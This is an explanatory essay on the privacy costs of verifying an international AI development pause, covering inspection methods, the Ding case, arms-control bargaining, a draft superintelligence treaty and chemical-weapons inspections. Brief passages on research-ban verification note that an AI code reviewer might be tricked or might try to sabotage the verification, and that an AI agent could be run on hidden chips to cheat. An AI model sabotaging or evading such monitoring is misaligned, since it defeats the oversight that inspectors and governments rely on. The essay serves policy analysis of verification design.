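# How Enforcing an AI Development Pause Could Expose Private Information

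## What a pause would have to prove, and which information is at stake

An AI development pause, also called a moratorium or a halt, is a rule that temporarily stops some or all training of more capable AI systems, or research on them. Two states might agree on one, or a government might impose one on the companies in its territory. In both cases, somebody has to check that the work has stopped, and this involves examining buildings and computer systems that hold a lot of information their owners want to keep private.

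Under the agreement, a data centre with twenty thousand AI chips might be allowed to keep running existing models, so customers can still use them to write code or translate letters, but not to train new ones. An inspector from the rival country could not tell which of the two the chips were doing by looking at them. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, a person in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. The inspector would have to examine something else, perhaps the software, the traffic between machines, the logs or the electricity use. She would learn a good deal more from most of these than whether the chips are training.

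### Training, serving and the two things to check

A model gets its abilities from training. The developer starts with a very large set of numbers, feeds in text or other data, measures how wrong the output is, adjusts the numbers slightly and repeats this a huge number of times. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model and needs only chips to run it. Running a finished model to answer a request is called inference, or serving. Training and inference use the same kinds of chips and much of the same arithmetic, so an inspector may find them hard to tell apart.

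Compute means both the hardware and the work it does, which engineers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Suppose each of the twenty thousand chips can do 10^15 operations a second and the operator keeps them 40% busy for ninety days. That comes to about 6 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who knows the number of chips and the dates can do this calculation.

Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, settings and data recipes that make training work better. A good training trick may fit on a page, so an inspector who understands it can remember it after she leaves the building. Taking a large model's weights is harder because they fill a huge file, which can only be moved out with equipment or a fast connection.

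The party that must show it complies is the prover, and the party that checks is the verifier. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verifier's job into two parts: checking that the declared uses of large-scale compute are what the prover claims, and finding out whether there are any undeclared uses. In the example, the operator declares that the chips spent the week answering customers' requests with an existing model. Checking that may require looking at models, data and code. But a truthful account of fifteen thousand chips does little to show compliance if the other five thousand were training something, or if the prover has an undisclosed second data centre. Finding undeclared uses requires different information: how many chips exist, where they are and how much power they draw.

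The paper covers only uses of thousands of high-end chips over several months, which excludes small projects. That limit already protects many people's secrets, but a broader pause that also covered research would have to give up some of that protection.

### Proving something without showing it

The verifier can sometimes rely on a record without seeing it. Two cryptographic tools make this possible, and both have everyday equivalents.

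A commitment fixes a piece of information now so that it can be revealed later but not changed. A football fan could make one by sealing his prediction for the cup final in an envelope and giving it to a friend, who can't read it while it is sealed. The computer version is a short fingerprint, called a hash, which a program calculates from a file. Changing a single number in the file gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can in practice work backwards from the fingerprint to the file. If the hidden content is guessable, like a chip count, the verifier could fingerprint every plausible number until one matched, so the prover mixes in a long random string first. A data centre's operator could hand over a fingerprint of each night's logs. Months later, the inspector picks a night, and the operator has to produce exactly the log he committed to. This prevents him from rewriting the log afterwards,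 but it doesn't prevent him from writing a false log in the first place.

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman has two balls, one red and one green, and her colour-blind friend thinks they are identical. He holds them behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. She says whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row would be one in 1,048,576. After twenty correct answers, he is convinced that the balls differ in colour, but he still doesn't know which one is red. In a pause, the statement would be something like "the training behind this model used fewer operations than the limit", and the weights and data would stay hidden. It is much harder to say whether anyone can do this for a full-sized training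 run.

### What could leak, and who would pay for it

Exposing information can do harm in at least three ways. A competitor may use it to win business, a rival state may use it to build better AI or weapons, or an attacker may use it to steal something else or sabotage the facility. Information often poses one of these risks without the others. For example, a list of a data centre's backup generators would be very useful to a saboteur but useless to a competing developer.

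| Information | Why a verifier might come near it | Who loses if it gets out | Main harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Testing a model or repeating part of its training | The developer and its home state | Commercial loss; rival's gain |
| Algorithmic secrets | Reading code to see what a job really does | The developer and its home state | Commercial loss; rival's gain |
| Training data | Checking that a run used the data it claimed | The developer, the data's owners, people described in it | Commercial loss |
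| Customers' prompts | Telling real requests from disguised training | Customers, and anyone they write about | Commercial loss; rival's gain if the customer is a ministry |
| Employees' communications | Looking for signs of a hidden project | Employees and their employer | Theft, through blackmail or recruitment |
| Chip counts and sites | Adding up what the prover could train | The operator and its home state | Rival's gain; sabotage |
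| Network, power and security layouts | Installing monitors and checking that nothing bypasses them | The operator and its home state | Theft or sabotage; commercial loss |

Customers' prompts already have a market price. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, describes a grey market of Chinese resellers who offer access to the American model Claude through overseas proxies. Some of these resellers sell their users' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Some losses fit none of the three harms. If the symptoms a patient typed into a chatbot are exposed, she loses her privacy whether or not anybody profits.

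Employees are also a source of evidence. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programmes and staff interviews among their verification methods. These have the advantage of needing hardly any new technology, but they put individuals at risk. An engineer who reports a secret training run to a foreign inspectorate needs protection from her own government.

Even chip counts and locations can be sensitive. *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, warns that resistance to verification is likely to be strongest where such basic facts could reveal other strategic information. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes why a state might attack a rival's data centres and chip factories. If the state believed that its rival was about to build a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability at nearly every mental task) and would gain a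 decisive military advantage from it, then striking first, by cyberattack or with conventional weapons, could look rational. The paper argues against a race and favours verified cooperation, but the same reasoning makes a verified list of data centres a list of targets, which would still be accurate immediately after a pause collapsed.

A government that pauses its own companies has no such plans for them. The risks in that case are more ordinary. An official could take a job with a competitor, or a foreign intelligence service could break into the regulator's files. The regulator can also end up holding every company's secrets, and Baker and colleagues list the concentration of information and power among the dangers of careless verification.

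### The Ding case

A recent US prosecution suggests how valuable the more mundane-looking items in the table can be. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material from Google's network to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The material contained trade secrets about computing infrastructure: the design of Google's own AI chips and of its systems built on graphics processors, a custom network card, the software for communication between chips, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

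Ding was setting up a company in China at the time. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a document he circulated in November 2023, which mentioned experience with Google's ten-thousand-card platform and continued, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Google was slow to notice. According to Mint, prosecutors also alleged that an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make him appear to be at the office while he was in China promoting the company.

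In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all the espionage counts. He found insufficient evidence that Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters's *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to twelve months less a day. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for what Ding had done. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years, according to Atkins's *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* (2026).

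The case isn't over. In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies that it connected to Ding. Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that Beijing protested and that the Justice Department had appealed the dismissal of the espionage charges. One of the five, the investment firm MiraclePlus, denies investing in Ding's start-up, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

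The contents of the files matter for a pause because an inspector who studied a data centre's racks, network and scheduling software closely enough to rule out hidden training would learn some of the same things. The case is only moderate evidence of damage. The jury's finding that Ding stole trade secrets doesn't show that anyone used them to build a working copy of Google's supercomputer, and his lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets at all. He also had about a year to copy files from his employer's network, which no sensible treaty would give an inspector.

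### What following is worth

Another way to estimate how much the secrets matter is to measure how far a rival trails the leader and how much of its progress comes from learning from the leader. In 2026 the usual comparison is between American and Chinese developers. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and publishes on AI, reports that China's best models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly sixteen times as much AI computing power. Based on computing power alone, the gap should be about thirteen months. 80,000 Hours attributes the smaller gap mostly to distillation, in which a developer puts millions of questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that distillation closes about half the gap,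 and 80,000 Hours compares the effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

These figures are consistent with each other. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same lead, a thirteen-month lead works out to a little more than three months per doubling. Recovering six and a half months would then take two doublings, or four times the chips. By the same rough arithmetic, an inspector who brought home a training method that doubled efficiency would gain her country about three months. That last figure is an illustration, and nobody has measured a leak of this kind.

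These estimates are uncertain. ChinaTalk puts the gap at six to seven months, and at thirteen to fourteen if Chinese developers could not follow American ones, but calls the evidence behind the distillation estimate useful but scarce. It uses an average of about seven months from the research group Epoch AI, which dates models by their public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, so the newsletter's author would add about two months to the estimated lead. The author also suspects that followers benefit from more than distillation, because a developer who waits can buy the same training material more cheaply, hear about techniques that have already worked, and perhaps steal something.

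If American developers stop releasing better models during a pause, Chinese developers will have less to imitate. ChinaTalk argues that the United States would therefore lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people assume. Inspections could partly undo this effect, because they would put foreign experts near American developers' methods just when there were fewer new models to copy. American inspectors would look at Chinese methods too, but the United States, being ahead, would have more to lose from an even exchange.

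### Transparency against security

Political scientists had already studied this problem in weapons treaties. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rivals seldom agree to limit arms, even though arming is expensive and both sides could often do better with limits. Fear of secret cheating, the standard explanation, can't fully account for this, because a state can address that fear by letting the other side inspect it.

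They argue that monitoring reveals too much. A deal must be transparent enough that the verifier would probably catch a cheat, and secure enough that what she learns doesn't give her a large military advantage. Inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or note targets. Even a voluntary report may let readers infer things its writer didn't intend to reveal. When no level of access meets both requirements, the two sides can't reach a deal, however much they want one.

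The paper puts this into a model of bargaining. With the prover closed to inspectors, so that the verifier relies on spies, intercepted messages and satellites, a deal can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, τ is the chance that the verifier detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded, and k is the cost of the attempt. S is the total value the deal creates over what both sides would get if it broke down. W is what the newly armed state could expect from a conflict, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is the largest reward the verifier can offer for good behaviour, multiplied by the chance that a cheating state loses it. The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. For an AI pause, a secret training run takes the place of arming. If τ is too low, the inequality fails.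 Letting inspectors in can raise τ, but in the model it can also improve the verifier's prospects in a conflict and worsen the prover's. The prover therefore risks more than the value of the lost secrets, because the verifier may decide that, with what she now knows, she would gain more by breaking the deal than by keeping it.

Coe and Vaynman find the pattern in three periods. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses, and the most successful limits covered large warships, which governments could count through espionage. In the Cold War, most agreements covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. After the Gulf War, they argue, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it feared what the United States would do with the results, not because it had weapons to hide. Other scholars have put more weight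 on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks are so hard to satisfy because only inspections the other side can't accept would satisfy them.

Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could presume guilt when a party refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. The Iraqi case also bears on this suggestion, because an innocent party with valuable secrets has a reason to refuse too.

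To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose that the prover gains 20 by cheating on a pause, keeps that gain even if the verifier finds out, and loses 100 if caught. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 20%, because the expected penalty is then 20. Now suppose that monitoring good enough to reach 20% exposes secrets worth 30 to the prover, and that the pause is worth 25 to it. The prover refuses, because the agreement would leave it 5 worse off. Lighter monitoring doesn't help, because at 10% detection the expected penalty is only 10 and cheating is worthwhile again. But if a better method of checking reaches 20% while exposing secrets worth only 10, the prover comes out 15 ahead and a deal is possible. A heavier penalty could also help, since 10% detection would be enough if the prover lost 200 when caught.

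The example treats lost secrets as a simple loss to the prover. It leaves out the danger that the verifier will use them to attack, and it leaves out losses to anyone else. Suppose that under the better method the prover loses 10 and its customers lose another 20, because inspectors read their prompts. The prover would still sign, and the customers' loss would not affect the bargain unless somebody made sure it was counted.

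How bad the trade-off is depends partly on whether an outsider can tell a technology's forbidden use from its permitted one, and on how far the technology is integrated into the rest of military and civilian life. Nuclear programmes are hard to judge from outside because much the same equipment produces reactor fuel and bomb material, but that material sits in a fairly small number of specialised places, and states have accepted close inspection of those. When the uses are hard to tell apart and the technology is widespread, the verifier has to look closely, and every close inspection reveals things unrelated to the agreement. Data centres seem to have both problems. The chips that might be training a forbidden model also serve banks, hospitals and perhaps a defence ministry.

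Katzke and Futerman disagree, at least about the most extreme case. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would look quite different from civilian AI and would be separate from the wider economy, and that verification has worked before under these conditions. This is plausible for a single enormous project in its own buildings, but less convincing for a developer that trains new models at night on the chips that serve its customers by day. A ban on only the largest training runs would need much less intrusive verification than a halt that also covers smaller runs and research, so how much private information a pause exposes depends heavily on what it covers.

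## A draft treaty to halt superintelligence: what inspectors would need to see

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley drafted the articles of a treaty for a broad halt, with notes explaining most of the rules. They think a halt, possibly for decades, is the only acceptable response to the risk that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity. They admit that in 2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to sign such a treaty. They also list leaks of sensitive information among its drawbacks.

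The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and collect the results.

### Thresholds, chips and code

The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. This limit is low. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used about three times as many to train its V3 model, and between fifty and a hundred models had exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but couldn't train them further with more than 10^23 operations. New runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need permission, and anyone could do smaller ones without it.

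To enforce these limits, governments would gather chips into declared sites. The rule would apply to any group of chips with more computing power than sixteen Nvidia H100s, which are widely used AI chips. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would be affected. Governments would have 120 days to find all such groups and bring them under monitoring. Owners would keep their chips, and a large data centre could stay where it was, but a small company might have to move its machines into someone else's building and use them remotely.

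The number sixteen comes from a calculation of computing time. Running at half capacity, sixteen H100s would take about a week to do 10^22 operations. They would take two years to do 10^24, which Scher and colleagues consider impractically slow for a cheat. A data centre with twenty thousand such chips could do 10^24 operations in about fourteen hours. An inspector who came once a month would miss it, so the treaty provides for continuous on-site monitoring, which could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and re-running some of the operator's declared jobs.

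Developers who train with permission would have to reveal the most. Before a training run of 10^22 to 10^24 operations, the developer must submit all the training code and give the technical body access to all the training data. Inspectors from the United States and China must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. The technical body can also demand copies of the model during and after training. A flat ban on runs of this size would expose less, since developers would have no training code to submit.

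If an American hospital group wanted to train a model on its patients' records using 5 × 10^22 operations, a Chinese official could refuse permission, and the technical body's staff could look through the records. The technical body may make exceptions for medical technology. Under the draft's safeguards, staff would get only supervised access to the data, the host would log what they looked at, and inspectors couldn't take away data or storage devices. These rules would make it difficult to take a million patient records, but they would do much less to protect a training method, because an inspector could remember it.

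Inspectors would also check that the code used only techniques from an approved list, because a new technique would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. A company that obeyed the treaty might still have unpublished methods that it developed before the treaty came into force. To use one in a monitored training run, the company would have to get it onto the list, which presumably means explaining it to officials from a rival state. Otherwise the company would have to train less efficiently. Scher and colleagues leave open whether the list would be public.

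### Who gets to keep a secret

The confidentiality rules mostly protect secrets from everyone except the United States and China, the two governments with the most use for them. The technical body must take precautions to protect commercial and state secrets, and inspectors on a challenge inspection (a short-notice visit to a suspected site) may pass on only what is relevant to the treaty. But the same article requires the technical body to give both countries all the information it receives or generates, unfiltered. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to insist on basing verification on their own analysis. If they're right, anything private has to be removed before the technical body receives it, because nobody is supposed to remove it afterwards.

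Model weights get more protection. The technical body could hold a copy of a model, but a government wouldn't get access to a model trained elsewhere unless the owner agreed. The body could still publish detailed information from its reviews of models if its head thought this might be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

Each government would also have to provide a register of its chips, with their locations, types, numbers and connections, and update it at least every ninety days. Another article permits members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Scher and colleagues see it as an advantage that chips are easier to disable when they are gathered together. The danger that a list of data centres could also serve as a list of targets is therefore partly deliberate.

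Military and intelligence sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors, though Scher and colleagues concede that other members might think this unfair. The United States and China also have a stronger protection in the rules for challenge inspections, which are modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention. The host must admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the Executive Council has unanimously approved the visit. As long as they sit on the council, the two countries could each veto an inspection of their own territory. This would protect secrets but make the inspections much less useful against the two countries that matter most.

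### The Pause Button

Some plans require less disclosure. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals measure by measure, including the "Compute Pause Button", which Al Ramiah and colleagues, Koopmanschap among them, put forward in 2025.

Like the draft treaty, the Pause Button involves on-site inspectors, cameras, challenge inspections, limits on the connections between chips, and tracking of newly made chips. It adds identity checks on computing providers' customers and licences enforced by chips' built-in software. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison doesn't list a register of chip locations, official approval of individual training runs, interviews, or monitoring of researchers' employment among its measures, though the draft treaty includes them all. Under the Pause Button, officials would see who was renting computing power. They would learn much less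 about what researchers were thinking or writing than under the draft treaty, but they would also be less likely to notice research that needed hardly any chips.

### Three scopes of pause

A pause could stop all use of large AI clusters, only training, or research too, and inspectors would need different evidence for each.

| What the pause stops | What the verifier must find out | Evidence needed | Secrets it touches |
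|---|---|---|---|
| All use of large AI chip clusters | Is the power off? | Chip counts; electricity and heat readings; cameras, or an inspector on site | Chip numbers, locations, power and security layouts |
| Training, while existing models still serve customers | What is each chip doing? | Chip counts; declared jobs; power and traffic measurements; some code; re-runs of sample jobs | Chip numbers and layouts; possibly weights, algorithmic secrets and customers' prompts |
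| Research on more capable AI | What are people and AI systems working on? | Code, experiment logs, interviews, activity on work devices, prompts and answers | Algorithmic secrets, unpublished ideas, employees' communications, users' prompts |

A full shutdown reveals the least about each site but is the most disruptive, because hospitals and banks lose the models they already use. Letting those models run restores most of the benefit, but inspectors then have to distinguish permitted from forbidden work on the same chips. Under a research ban, inspectors also have to make that distinction for people who may be far from any data centre. The draft treaty combines a training ban with a research ban and keeps a full shutdown in reserve for cases where monitoring fails.

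All three require a search for undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. But the data centres it had identified held only 15% of the total. Satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s but may miss smaller ones. Investigators would have to look for the smaller ones through sales records, building permits and informants. Even a complete shutdown would therefore involve searching many business records.

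Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could build up to the treaty in stages. At an early stage, both would make confidential annual disclosures about their most consequential systems, including what each system can do, what hardware it runs on and where the data centres are, but not its weights or algorithms. This would let them practise exchanging information before either had to reveal anything that the other could use to train a better model, although the data centre locations would already be sensitive.

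There may also be ways to enforce a training ban without reading code. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group but a very slow connection to the outside. A group could send written answers to customers, which take up little space, but couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger updates that chips share during a big training run. An inspector would learn how the machines were connected and would need physical access to check that nobody had added a cable, but she wouldn't see any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication, so a limit that works now might not work in a few years.

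### Why signing today might mean switching off

The draft treaty puts the burden of proof on the chip owner. If the technical body can't get enough assurance that chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off, and inspectors or other approved methods must continually confirm that they stay off.

With today's tools, this could happen often. Scher and colleagues think that current remote monitoring probably has security flaws that owners could exploit. In 2025 they estimated that chips inspectors could trust remotely were two to five years away, not counting the time needed to install them. Until then, they write, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or a shutdown. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart had found that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research before they could be used. They also pointed out that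 physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors with worse tools would therefore have to see more in person.

So a treaty signed today would probably mean switching off many data centres, including any whose owners refused to let a rival's inspectors near the running machines. Koopmanschap and Barten treat complete shutdown as the reliable last resort, since an operator can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. They regard most of the more sophisticated methods as ways to avoid a shutdown.

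AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* makes a more optimistic case based on simple inspection. Inspectors would work alongside the staff of AI companies and data centres, examine the hardware and research projects, and question employees about their work. The article suggests that they could also have the company's own AI agents, or trusted outside ones, read company data and flag possible violations. Under these conditions, hiding a large training run would be about as hard as taking off from an airport without the air-traffic controller noticing.

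This is fairly convincing for large training runs, but it requires far more access than most companies would willingly give, especially to foreigners. A government that paused only its own companies could start such inspections quickly, because its officials already inspect banks and nuclear plants. An American developer would have much stronger reasons to resist if the inspectors questioning its engineers and reading its files worked for China. A shutdown might then be easier to accept, despite the cost, because inspectors would only have to check that the machines stayed idle.

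### Research that needs only eight chips

Scher and colleagues restrict research as well as training because better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous value each year. If sixteen H100s were the right limit today, three more years of such progress would bring the equivalent limit to less than one. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers. They propose the research ban partly to avoid such monitoring, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong in any case.

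A lot of AI research doesn't need many chips either. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who also worked on the draft treaty, studied how much computing power went into developing the algorithmic innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. According to Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026), about half of those innovations needed less than eight H100s' worth of computing capacity, or around 10^21 operations in total. Eight chips is half of what the draft treaty lets anyone keep without monitoring, and 10^21 operations is a tenth of what a developer may use without permission. A small team could do this kind of work in an ordinary office without declaring anything.

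Scher knows of no method for reliably finding every group of chips this small. Inspectors would have to look for other traces of the research, which are mostly in people's heads, notes and code. The number of relevant people is at least limited. Scher estimates tens of thousands overall, and the draft treaty paper puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000.

Barnett counted innovations in two models, which doesn't show that the half that needed little compute produced half of the progress. Practitioners also report that many ideas work in small experiments and then fail in large ones. Some of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales, so a researcher would eventually need a bigger cluster to test them. If inspectors monitored all the bigger clusters, they could catch a forbidden method when somebody tried to use it there, without having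 watched its inventor beforehand. But this wouldn't work against a government with a secret data centre.

### The most demanding checks

Scher lists 28 mechanisms for verifying a research ban. They cover hidden projects, declared organisations, declared chips, and the spread of know-how and dangerous models. He ranks the mechanisms within each group by informally judging their benefits and drawbacks, including loss of privacy. He warns that some may prove undesirable.

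Some verification methods expose very little private information. Whistleblower channels, which Scher ranks first for finding hidden projects, produce information only when somebody decides to report something. The draft treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum and cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting a violation. A company could have several employees from different divisions regularly sign statements that no forbidden research is taking place, although employees who lie well could still deceive inspectors.

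For declared organisations, Scher's top choice is automated code review. An AI system would screen all of a company's production and research code, and perhaps its experiment logs and research documents. This material contains nearly all of the company's algorithmic secrets. As a safeguard, the system would report to human inspectors only findings relevant to the ban, for example that some code contains a new training algorithm. Even that finding would be useful to a competitor, but much less so than the code.

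It would be hard to find a reviewer that both sides trust. The company might worry that an outside AI system would leak its secrets, while the inspectors might worry that the company's own system would overlook things. Scher adds that somebody could trick the reviewing system, or that the system might try to sabotage the verification. Inspectors would also need proof that the system had screened all the code.

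Scher also proposes full-time resident auditors. A few AI companies now accept a milder version of this from outside evaluators. An auditor who spends a year in an office would learn things that aren't in any file, such as which projects the managers argue about and which engineers are unhappy. The precedent is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Those inspectors work for the plant's own government, but the auditors in the draft treaty would come from the United States and China. The draft's main safeguard is that reports to the Executive Council must keep as much sensitive information confidential as possible.

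Companies would probably prefer a less intrusive option: keeping records of meetings, code changes and computing jobs, and giving inspectors only the records they request. Scher considers this weaker evidence. Commitments could make it stronger, since a company that had handed over fingerprints of its code in advance couldn't rewrite the code before an audit without being detected.

Monitoring software on work devices intrudes more on employees' private lives. Depending on its design, it could pick up messages, files and browsing, including an engineer's email to her doctor or her application for another job. Scher suggests analysing the data automatically to preserve privacy. Many companies and government departments already run similar software, so the main change would be oversight by outside inspectors. A researcher who wanted to cheat could use a laptop at home. To address this, Scher's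 list includes secure workplaces that ban personal devices, along with checks on badge records and network activity. He ranks this measure last for declared organisations.

Reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters is a more targeted check, and Scher considers it especially valuable. Someone who had developed a forbidden method on a few hidden chips would probably want a large cluster to make full use of it, and the review could catch the method there. The review exposes a company's training methods but doesn't require anyone to read employees' messages. Here too, Scher suggests automating it.

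A review of training data would look for forbidden improvements in the data, such as too much text written by other AI systems. The review would expose the developer's data recipe and perhaps personal information in the data. Automated detectors could do some of the searching, and the draft treaty requires supervised access and logs. But inspectors would first have to know that the developer had shown them the data it actually used, and Scher says the methods for proving this need more research.

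Classifying inference content is the check that would affect the most people. Software would examine users' prompts, the models' answers and any tools the models used for signs of forbidden research. AI companies already do this to detect other kinds of misuse. Scher thinks adding AI research to the kinds of misuse they look for would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the software covered everything would be hard. Users could also disguise their requests. Because serving a model takes relatively few chips, the check gives high confidence only if it covers virtually every relevant cluster.

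Under the proposed safeguard, a human would read a conversation only if the software flagged it. How much privacy this preserves depends on the software's error rate. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 100 involve forbidden research. The software catches 90 of those but also flags one in 10,000 innocent conversations. Human reviewers would then receive about 10,090 conversations a day, more than 99% of them innocent. These figures are invented, but the same problem would arise with any rare offence.

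### The privacy objection

Employees and users could reasonably object to all this. Most of them will never do forbidden research, and few of the users will know how. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China could interview people who used to work on restricted topics and track where they work now, even if they had moved on to something harmless. A researcher's home government could sit in on the interview to prevent misconduct, but this may not reassure her if she wants to report that government.

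Scher similarly warns that, without adequate safeguards, the mechanisms could lead to security leaks, and bad actors could use them to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or extend surveillance. Well-meaning officials could also do damage by applying the rules badly.

Scher and colleagues answered a version of this objection in 2025. They accept that authoritarian governments could abuse the treaty's centralised chips and tracking of researchers. But they argue that the present course is much more dangerous, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. They add that the American government already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. They also argue that narrow legal powers, control by several countries, and transparency could reduce the risk of abuse.

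For readers who share the draft treaty's premise that superintelligence could cause a disaster, the danger is a strong argument for some verification. It doesn't help much in choosing between inspecting a company's training code and reading its employees' messages, since both are supposed to prevent the same disaster. Existing surveillance also doesn't show that more would be safe. Control by several countries could prevent a single government from abusing the system, but it would also expose the same private information to more officials.

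AI systems may do much of the research themselves by the time anybody signs a treaty. Scher points out that monitoring them closely would raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. Inspectors could record everything an AI agent did at work without monitoring anyone's private life. But the records would still contain code from the organization using the agent and whatever people had told it. AI systems are also easier to copy and harder to find than human researchers, so someone trying to cheat could run one on chips that the inspectors didn't know about.

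## Chemical, biological and nuclear inspections: how secrets were protected or leaked

The draft treaty's challenge inspections are based on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997 and has 193 members. Many ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics or ink, so inspectors have to visit commercial plants whose owners have competitors. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

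Most of their visits are routine. According to guidance from DESNZ, the British energy department, the UK must declare every year which sites work with certain chemicals, and inspectors visit some declared sites around the world to check. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection at any site in that member's territory, declared or not.

### Managed access, step by step

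The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* describes what happens when one country suspects a factory in another. The suspecting country sends the OPCW a plan of the site, its suspicion and the information behind it. The host gets at least twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and none of them may be a citizen of either state. If the host dislikes the proposed boundary, it can suggest a larger one, and the two sides may spend up to 72 hours at the site negotiating. Meanwhile, the host must record every vehicle that leaves, until the inspectors take over at the exits. They must be inside within 108 hours of arriving in the country. A host that used every delay would therefore have about five days between the notice and the inspectors' entry.

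Managed access starts at this point. The host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors will see in each place. The host may put papers away, cover equipment, log off computers and limit laboratory tests to checking for banned chemicals or their breakdown products. It can also ask inspectors to pick a certain number of buildings or rooms at random instead of entering them all. If a site has fifty rooms and the inspectors open five at random, they have a 10% chance of finding the one room that contains a violation. If ten rooms contain violations, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 69%.

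In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspicion. It might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. For example, a company hiding a reactor's design under a cover could let an inspector wipe an outlet valve and test the wipe for nerve agent. The inspector would learn whether the wipe contained nerve agent without learning how the reactor works.

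The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* limits what inspectors may collect and governs how it is protected. Inspectors may ask only for what they need and may not record unrelated things they see. Photographs and plans that matter only for one plant can be kept locked up there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave, and a separate ban on disclosure has no end date. The OPCW must give a country thirty days' notice before clearing an employee to see that country's confidential information. A leaker faces discipline and, in serious cases, the loss of legal immunity. But the OPCW itself isn't liable, so a company couldn't claim damages from it for a stolen process.

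Inspectors are also forbidden to tell any government what they learned in another country. Members routinely receive each other's declarations and general reports on inspections, but not everything the inspectors saw. The draft AI treaty, by contrast, would give the United States and China all the information its technical body received.

The best-known breach of these rules involved the OPCW's investigation of a suspected chlorine attack in Douma, Syria. In 2019, internal documents about the investigation became public. The OPCW later released the report of an independent investigation into possible breaches of confidentiality, which concluded that two former inspectors had broken the rules. The documents were about a dispute over the Douma findings, not a company's methods, but the case shows that a secrecy agreement may not stop someone who thinks he has a good reason to talk.

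### Why chemical companies accepted inspections

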